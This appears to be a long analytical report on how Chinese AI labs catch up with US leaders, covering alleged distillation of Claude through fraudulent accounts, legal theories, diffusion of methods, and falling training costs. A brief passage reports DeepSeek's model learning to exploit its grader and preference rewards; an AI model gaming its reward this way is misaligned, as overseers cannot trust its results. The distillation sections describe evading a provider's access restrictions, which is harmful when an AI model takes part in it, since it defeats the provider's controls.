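Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its February post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which the company said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP.

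| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | Over 28.8 million | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

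DeepSeek, the best-known company accused, made less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there. They also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, as a reward model would. A developer making training data needs both kinds of output, which few ordinary customers would request in large numbers.

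MiniMax's traffic is harder to interpret. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Anthropic presents this as a distiller switching to a better teacher model. Programmers who used Claude for their daily work would probably switch just as fast, and the NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax did use Claude's coding tool to develop its own software. Some of the 13 million exchanges may therefore have been ordinary work. Anthropic would reply that the volume, structure and narrow focus of the requests looked nothing like normal use, and that it could match their timing to MiniMax's public product plans.

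Anthropic says it identified each of the three companies with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behavior. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check it because the post contains a summary and one made-up prompt similar to the real ones, with no account records or actual exchanges.

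Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the labs got around this with false accounts and intermediaries. The intermediaries also served ordinary customers, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated the labs' traffic from everyone else's. SCSP, which shares Anthropic's concern, describes the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and notes that using an intermediary doesn't prove a customer is distilling.

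The Alibaba figures illustrate how hard that separation is. SCSP dates the activity from April 22 to June 5, 2026. Over those 45 days, it averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer could make that many requests, so a single account would not have stood out by its volume, and Anthropic had to find the pattern across thousands of accounts.

Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues in the February post that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check them. Google has also reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, and xAI has made similar accusations.

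The accused companies have said little publicly about these figures. Neither Anthropic's post nor *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a *Fortune* article from the following day, includes a response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. According to SCSP, Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about supplying chips, but that denial does not address distillation.

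### From exchanges to particular models

Anthropic's February post doesn't name the models that the three developers supposedly trained on Claude's answers. The agencies' advisory does so for several companies:

| Developer | Alleged teachers | Model or skills allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Several Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
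| StepFun | Several Claude and GPT models | Step 4, mainly coding and agent work |
| Alibaba | Several Claude models, GPT-5 | Qwen models' software engineering, customer service and other skills |

The sixth company is Zhipu, which the agencies call by its newer name, Z.AI. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies allege Zhipu had collected billions of tokens from the American models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

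The claim about Kimi K3 is the most striking because K3 did so well at its launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had 37 days to collect Fable 5's outputs, train on them and ship the result. That is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning, which can be very quick, but not for Fable 5 to have influenced K3's pretraining much. If the claim is correct, Moonshot had a strong model nearly ready and used Fable 5 to improve it.

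The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so a developer can train on its outputs without an OpenAI account. Counting such training together with fraudulent use of Claude conflates two very different practices.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. This inference is weak because the volume of data doesn't show whether distillation was central to a model's development or a minor refinement at the end. Billions of tokens is a lot of fine-tuning data but less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3, and even a small amount of data can have a large effect.

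### What Chinese researchers have published themselves

The clearest evidence that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models comes from the developers' own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements. The resulting story, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a practice that began in university research and has spread into industry, where companies now sell software to automate it and hire people to prepare the data.

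In November 2024, two months before R1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

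Alibaba researchers published a similar method in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate a team of AI agents. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not reply to Reuters' requests for comment.

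In these papers, the researchers say which outputs they used and which models they trained on them, so there is no need to infer this from server logs. But the trained models are mostly small or experimental, and the teacher models are all older than GPT-5, which the agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling. The papers make it more believable that Alibaba would distill GPT-5 or Claude for its main products, though they don't show that it did.

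They also suggest that many Chinese researchers saw nothing to hide, since a team does not usually publish a method and name the teacher model if it considers the method shameful or illegal.

The claim that the outputs mattered has the least direct evidence. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Just Security argues for sanctions but acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much any one campaign improved a model.

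### A standard technique

At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard way to develop AI and that it was open to acting against real theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. It made no specific commitments.

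The Chinese government also promotes distillation. In January 2026 eight of its agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports the technique, since smaller models are cheaper to run in factories. The documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distill American models in particular. The claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns may be right, but its support for distillation in general does not show that it ordered the misuse of Claude.

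The first half of China's defense is correct, and the American side agrees with it. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says frontier labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. American academics have also trained models on the outputs of companies' models. The s1 team, for example, used reasoning traces from Google's Gemini to teach a Qwen model to reason. The American side objects to distilling another company's model without permission, at great scale, to compete with that company.

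American companies also benefit from Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, uses them for customer support and internal code, according to FDD. This doesn't excuse false accounts, because the Chinese developers published those weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it says the Chinese labs did.

Many people found it hard to sympathize with Anthropic for a different reason. In September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. The settlement covered about 500,000 works, at around $3,000 each. Lichtenberg quotes a Reddit user who responded to the February accusations with "How the turn tables". Anthropic's conduct doesn't affect whether MiniMax broke Anthropic's terms, though the comparison is a fair comment on the industry's habits.

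### Contracts and the law

If the companies did what Anthropic and OpenAI allege, they almost certainly broke the terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training a competing system on Claude without its permission. Anthropic also bars access from China and by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the companies it accuses would have broken its terms just by using Claude.

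Breaking a company's terms is not automatically a crime, and distillation itself is not illegal. The House committee, which used the word "unlawful," and the many people who speak of "theft" go further than any court has on the evidence made public so far. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu, they said only that some of the activity could amount to theft.

One legal theory is that the outputs are trade secrets. Just Security calls this a novel question, and a company that sells its model's answers to millions of customers can't easily argue that the answers are secret. By contrast, Google had never offered anyone the internal documents at issue in a more ordinary case of industrial espionage, that of its former engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than two thousand pages of them, as Mahmood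 told the committee.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorized access to computers, may fit better. Just Security suggests that prosecutors could use it against people who deliberately used false credentials to get past a company's restrictions. The crime would be the access itself, so prosecutors would not need to show that any output was used to train a Chinese model, which is the hardest part of the case to prove.

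Even a strong case would be difficult to enforce against people in China. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in breach of its terms, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. When Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026, it did not announce a lawsuit against any of the three companies. A trial would be one of the few ways to get both the American companies' logs and the Chinese companies' training data examined.

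## How fast do methods and know-how spread between labs?

Besides training on the outputs of a leader's model (distillation), followers can learn how the leader built it by reading papers, studying released models, and hiring or talking to people from the leading lab. The main idea behind an advance in AI has usually reached rivals within months. The practical details spread more slowly, so followers still have to do a lot of the research themselves.

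### What imitation costs in other industries

In the 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly rivals learned their secrets. Rivals typically learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

These figures are rough. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, prepared similar questions for a survey of small and medium-sized Belgian firms. In test interviews, managers could easily say whether rivals had found out about their plans but struggled to say how long it took.

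In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied the next step, copying the product, using data on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much money as the innovator and 70% as much time, as Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. But for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original innovation. Fourteen products had no imitator yet, so the researchers relied on the innovator's own estimates for those.

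For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had built up know-how over years of related work. Patents don't disclose that know-how, and rivals can't easily get it. Patents gave limited protection. Imitators copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11%.

Imitation time in this study runs from the start of the imitator's own research, so a lead also depends on when the imitator starts. If the innovator needs *T* months and the imitator begins *s* months after the innovator did, then at the average ratio

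lead = *s* + 0.7*T* − *T* = *s* − 0.3*T*.

Early news of what a leader is working on can shorten its lead a great deal. Suppose the innovator needs 20 months to develop a product and a rival needs 14 months to match it. The rival will be 14 months behind if it starts on launch day, but only six months behind if it hears about the project after 12 months and starts then.

These ratios don't transfer directly to AI, because they come from old data on physical products and include the cost of factories. Secrets may also last longer in AI. Anyone can test a finished model, but the way a lab trained it is a process, and Mansfield notes in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* that some economists have argued that firms can often keep new processes secret.

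The finding that copying is expensive does seem to hold. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They wouldn't need to run so many experiments if they could look up what works. Some of those experiments may be original research, but an imitator also has to find out which of the leader's apparent methods matter and whether they work on its own models.

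### What each route passes on

A good research paper explains a method, gives evidence that it works, and often includes enough equations and settings for a competent team to try it. It usually leaves out the training data and most of the failed attempts, which may have taken most of the researchers' time.

With open weights, a follower can study the model's design and train it further for much less than it would cost to train a new model from scratch. Published code also saves engineering work. But the weights don't reveal the data or the training steps that produced them, so a company that adapts someone else's model may be unable to build the next model itself.

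People who move between labs can bring knowledge that never gets into papers, such as which experiments failed and which problems appear only in very large training runs. They can't legally bring the code or the data, and what they know goes out of date. Aschenbrenner claims that someone could pass on a lab's key algorithms in a one-hour call. That may be true of the ideas, but a call wouldn't pass on the kind of know-how that made some of the products Mansfield studied expensive to copy.

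Staff also move toward the leaders. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but that the richest labs can hire people back and many academics join those labs. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

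Informal talk is the hardest route to observe. The best evidence comes from the steel industry. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American firms that made steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded technical know-how with other firms, including competitors, and some trained a competitor's workers for free. Von Hippel had included the eleventh because others in the industry told him it was an exception.

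The engineers expected a favor in return for what they shared, and they held back anything they thought vital to their own firm. They sometimes misjudged what was vital. One firm kept its method for rolling an unusual steel shape secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting.

If AI researchers trade know-how on similar terms, the closely matched American leaders probably learn the most from each other. A follower with little to offer would learn less, and one across the Pacific would learn even less.

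Finally, just knowing that something works can help a follower. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. Suppose a lab has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and can test one at a time. It will need 5.5 tests on average to find the right one. A follower that knows which idea worked needs only one test, though it still has to make the idea work.

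### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), revealed to rivals that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think through a problem before answering. Two charts showed that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more training and with more time to think. The announcement also described what the model had learned to do, such as correcting its mistakes and trying a different approach when stuck.

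OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training data or the amount of compute. It published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

This was enough for several other labs to train similar models. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Two days later, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described a reasoning model that Moonshot had also trained with reinforcement learning. Moonshot can't have built its model from DeepSeek's paper in two days, so the two Chinese labs had reached a similar result at almost the same time.

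American rivals may have been much quicker. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model that soon, so if the rumor is true, the idea spread much faster than release dates suggest.

Reasoning was probably easier to copy than most advances, because a lab could add it to a model it had already pretrained instead of taking months to pretrain a new one. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024, well before o1, so it already had the main method and people who knew how to use it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is largely a guess.

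Some of the other early imitations are weaker evidence of how methods spread, because their developers trained them on o1's answers. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team did so openly. DeepSeek says that R1 did not learn its reasoning this way.

### What DeepSeek then published

*DeepSeek-R1* made a working training recipe public. For mathematics and code, the model earned rewards for answers that a program checked as correct, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided grading the reasoning with a second neural network because it had found that the model would learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of solving the problems.

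DeepSeek later published a longer version that added the settings for each training stage and test results for the intermediate models. The table shows three of the tests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | Aider-Polyglot (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| New start: fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
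| Then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 25.6 |
| Then fine-tuning on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 |
| Then a final round of reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

A rival can learn from this what each training step does. The few thousand examples made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. The next stage recovered most of the loss in mathematics. The final round mainly made the model better at following instructions and writing answers that users prefer.

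DeepSeek also explained some of its mistakes. In the final round of training, it used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit those rewards when trained on them for longer. A follower would normally have to discover this for itself or hire someone who had. DeepSeek released R1's weights as well, but not its training data.

Anyone could read how to train a reasoning model just over four months after OpenAI released one without disclosing its method. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely the published method matches OpenAI's, but followers can use it to train a working reasoning model either way.

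### Reproducing AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape of a protein, impressed biologists at the CASP14 competition in late 2020. DeepMind at first described the design only in outline. Outsiders knew, for example, that the system used attention, a central mechanism in language models, and that a single network turned data on related proteins into a finished structure. They didn't know the exact architecture or DeepMind's training techniques.

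A small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, on July 15, 2021, about seven months later. DeepMind published its full method the same day, so the academics had worked without it.

The academics' system, RoseTTAFold, came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI, reading the figures off a chart, puts RoseTTAFold's average score on the CASP14 proteins at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2's at 90.2%. The academics had trained their system for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch estimates was about half of DeepMind's compute. That may explain some of the ten-point difference, but Epoch thinks AlphaFold 2 also made better use of its compute. If so, the details DeepMind had held back accounted for several of those points.

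### How Chinese labs build on one another

Many Chinese developers publish their methods and weights, so they don't have to reconstruct each other's work from hints. DeepSeek, for example, published multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the information a model stores about earlier text so that the model needs less memory to run. It also published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it used to train R1. GRPO scores each attempt at a question against other attempts at the same question, so the developer doesn't have to train a second large model to predict how well each attempt will do.

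*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an early 2026 article in the newsletter AI Proem, reports what people in the industry said in Beijing. One person at a frontier lab claimed that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3 and that Zhipu built GLM-5 on V3.2. Another said that their own company could spend months on experiments and get a worse result than if it had waited for DeepSeek's next release.

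These claims are anonymous and unverified, and "built on" could mean anything from borrowing a design to starting from DeepSeek's weights. For Kimi K2.5, borrowing the design is more likely. Its documentation describes further training of Moonshot's own base model on about 15 trillion tokens, as much data as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Zhipu also built its own system for reinforcement learning.

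The newsletter also describes training data spreading through suppliers. An American lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labeled data, on condition that the vendor not sell it to anyone else for a month or two. After that, Chinese labs allegedly buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. This is hearsay too, but it resembles what von Hippel found in the steel industry, where equipment suppliers noticed what one mill had changed and soon told the others. If this is common, part of the lag is the length of an exclusive contract and has little to do with distillation or published research.

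DeepSeek's open work gave other Chinese labs a good starting point, and some of them have since gone further. If DeepSeek's releases still set the limit for the others, its own models should usually be among the best. But Moonshot made the strongest Chinese models of the second half of 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's tests.

### Borrowing in both directions

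American companies can use all of this too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The best-known case is the American company behind the coding tool Cursor. Chinese observers accused it of relying heavily on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a profile of Moonshot by Liu (2026). In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees also named the company among the American companies adopting Chinese models.

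Borrowed methods are harder to spot than borrowed models because closed labs seldom say how they train. But Epoch AI notes that the large American labs still follow the academic literature. They could read about GRPO and MLA as easily as Chinese labs could.

Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because the leader keeps that advantage if both sides adopt the same improvement. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch cites one study of other industries in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's own market value. That benefit is real but small compared with a tenfold gap in compute.

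The argument is sound but incomplete, because the two sides don't gain equally from each exchange. A lab that is behind has more to learn, and knowing what the leader did can save it a long search. But as long as the best Chinese labs publish their methods and the best American ones don't, the American labs can read Chinese methods in full while the Chinese labs have to guess at theirs. Some of the benefit of Chinese openness therefore goes to the companies the Chinese labs are trying to catch.

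### How far the leaders have stopped publishing

Leading labs used to publish their most important ideas. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in enough detail for others to build one. For o1 in 2024, OpenAI published only an announcement and a few charts. DeepMind took a middle course with AlphaFold 2, publishing the whole method after a delay, but AlphaFold 2 was a scientific tool rather than a product with close competitors.

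In 2025 and 2026, some companies hid their models' reasoning traces and also became more reluctant to release weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward. A year later, Meta was reportedly discussing whether to drop its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favor of a closed one. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta's next generation of models was reportedly going to be closed at launch, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba still releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

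Some followers have become more open. The Chinese company Baidu was committed to closed models until it released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. A company that is behind can win users and a reputation by giving its work away, while a leader that does so helps its rivals catch up.

The number of papers a lab publishes is a poor guide to how open it is. Von Hippel thought that nineteenth-century ironmakers, who seemed to share their furnace designs freely, may have published some of them only after they had stopped being secret. An AI lab could likewise publish regularly without telling its rivals anything new. In 2026 the most useful public accounts of how to train a strong model come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, so a developer who relies on published research is learning mainly from other followers.

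## What do falling costs do to a lead?

A follower can also reach the leader's current level of ability by waiting, because the cost of training a model to a given level falls every year. Most estimates of the yearly fall are between threefold and twentyfold. Waiting doesn't by itself bring a follower closer to the leader, since the leader can use most of the same savings to build something better. Falling costs matter most when someone needs only an old level of ability.

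When people say AI is getting cheaper, they may mean any of three costs. The training cost is what a developer pays once to create a model. The running cost is what the host pays each time the model answers. The price is what customers pay, which normally covers the running cost plus a profit margin. Cheaper training helps a follower that wants to build its own model, while someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it.

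### Training a model to a fixed level

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, a model predicts text better if it has more parameters or more training data, and each passing year has the same effect as adding more of both. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly five to 14 months), which is a nearly threefold fall each year.

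If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

cost = starting cost / *r*^*t*.

The table applies this to a level of ability that first cost $100 million to reach.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million |
| 10-fold | $10 million | $1 million |
| 20-fold | $5 million | $250,000 |

Chips also get cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with the threefold fall, this would bring the $100 million down to about $24 million after one year and just under $6 million after two.

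Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, now thinks the fall is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he guesses that developers need about ten times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. This figure includes post-training, which the 2024 paper left out. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The 2024 paper assumed that all labs were equally efficient at any given time, which is false and may have biased its result a lot in either direction.

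Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how much less compute a follower needs each year to match a level of capability that an earlier model has reached. For each of several scores on the Intelligence Index, he found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them. The typical fall was 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and almost 60-fold by another. For individual scores it ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, because some of the lines rest on a handful of models released within a few months. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

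Commenters on the article gave two reasons these figures may be too high. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training the model to running it.

### Where the savings come from

A tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is hard to reconcile with how little model designs changed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out that almost six years separate the two models, so at that rate V3 would use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2.

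One explanation is that some improvements save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with older and newer methods. They then extended the trends to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012:

- The switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer contributed a factor of 352.
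- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data contributed 3.7.
- Everything else they counted contributed about 2.6.

At a scale about a million times smaller, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a decade. If this is right, a university lab has gained far less from new algorithms than OpenAI has. The leading Chinese developers also train at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with almost 300 times the compute of the study's 2023 benchmark. However, the researchers extrapolated very far, since their largest LSTM runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute at which they estimate the gain.

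Better training data is another explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it 1.57-fold a year. That rate roughly measures what a developer could gain for free from published work, though at a small scale, where many improvements to model design have little effect. It excludes the data that leading labs buy or generate. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data.

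Distillation also appears to save training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, though that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Ho notes that distillation makes an existing level of capability cheaper to reach but doesn't take a developer with the same compute to a higher one. It therefore helps followers more than the leader, and is one reason the cost of catching up may fall faster than the cost of advancing the frontier.

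### Running costs and prices

Outsiders can rarely see what it costs a company to run its model, so they usually study prices instead. Epoch AI looked at the cheapest models that matched earlier ones on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell 40-fold a year. For other score levels and tests, its estimates range from ninefold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, which ends in early 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

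Price per token can mislead because reasoning models write many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. From April 2024 to October 2025, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

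They also tried to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. Anyone can host open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to running costs. Using only these models and removing the effect of cheaper chips, they estimated that better software cut running costs about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, attributes most of this reduction to distillation. It also warns that the figure doesn't confirm the threefold fall in training compute, because the two measure different things.

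Newer models can also do the same work with fewer tokens. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarizes work by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. The saving in money would be smaller if GPT-5.2 cost more per token.

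Prices fall more slowly for customers who keep buying from the same part of the market. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Today's economy model is much better than one from 2023, so these customers get part of the benefit as higher quality.

| What falls | Source | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
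| Compute for pretraining | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Compute for all training | Epoch AI | Guess made in 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Compute to match an earlier model | Scher | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Compute for small models, public methods and data | Dwarkesh | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Price of GPT-4's level in science | Epoch AI | 2023–2024 | 40-fold |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
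| Token price within a market tier | Du | 2020–2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money.

Suppose the leader spends $100 million a year on training, a follower spends $11 million, and costs fall threefold a year. After two years, the follower can afford to train the model that the leader built at the start, but the leader's $100 million now buys training that would originally have cost $900 million. Each budget buys nine times as much as before, so the leader is still as far ahead, and it will be the first to discover what the next level of ability makes possible.

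In their basic argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency improvements, and that each can use only models it trained itself. They then relax each assumption.

Spending has risen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' requests rather than training, but a leader's advantage grows if its training budget grows faster than its followers' budgets.

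Efficiency gains don't benefit all developers equally. A leader that keeps its methods secret benefits from them before its rivals do, and if Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are right, the biggest spenders also gain more from the same method. Distillation favors followers, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

The assumption that developers use only their own models fails completely when someone releases a strong model's weights, because everyone else can then use that model without paying to train it.

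### When an old level is enough

The leader's advantage matters only while better models are more useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a more accurate one would now be hardly more useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, further efficiency gains only help others catch up.

An attacker may face a similar ceiling. Someone who wants to break into an unpatched computer needs a model good enough for that job, and gains little from a better one. If training such a model first cost $100 million, it would cost about $1.2 million four years later with costs falling threefold a year, or $10,000 with costs falling tenfold a year. If a suitable open-weight model already exists, the attacker pays only to run it.

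The leader's newer models can still help defenders. In software, a stronger model may find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one had helped design. For such dangers, the time between the first model that can help an attacker and the first cheap model that can do so matters more than who is ahead.

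### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example of a follower matching leaders' earlier performance at low cost. DeepSeek reported that the training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure covers pretraining and a small amount of post-training.

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 leaves out salaries, earlier research and experiments. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for omitting research costs, although DeepSeek's paper had said it excluded them. The omitted costs are large. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of the generation used to train V3, which Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, values at about $1 billion. If the report is right and all the chips could have worked on V3 at once, the final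 training run would have taken about 56 hours.

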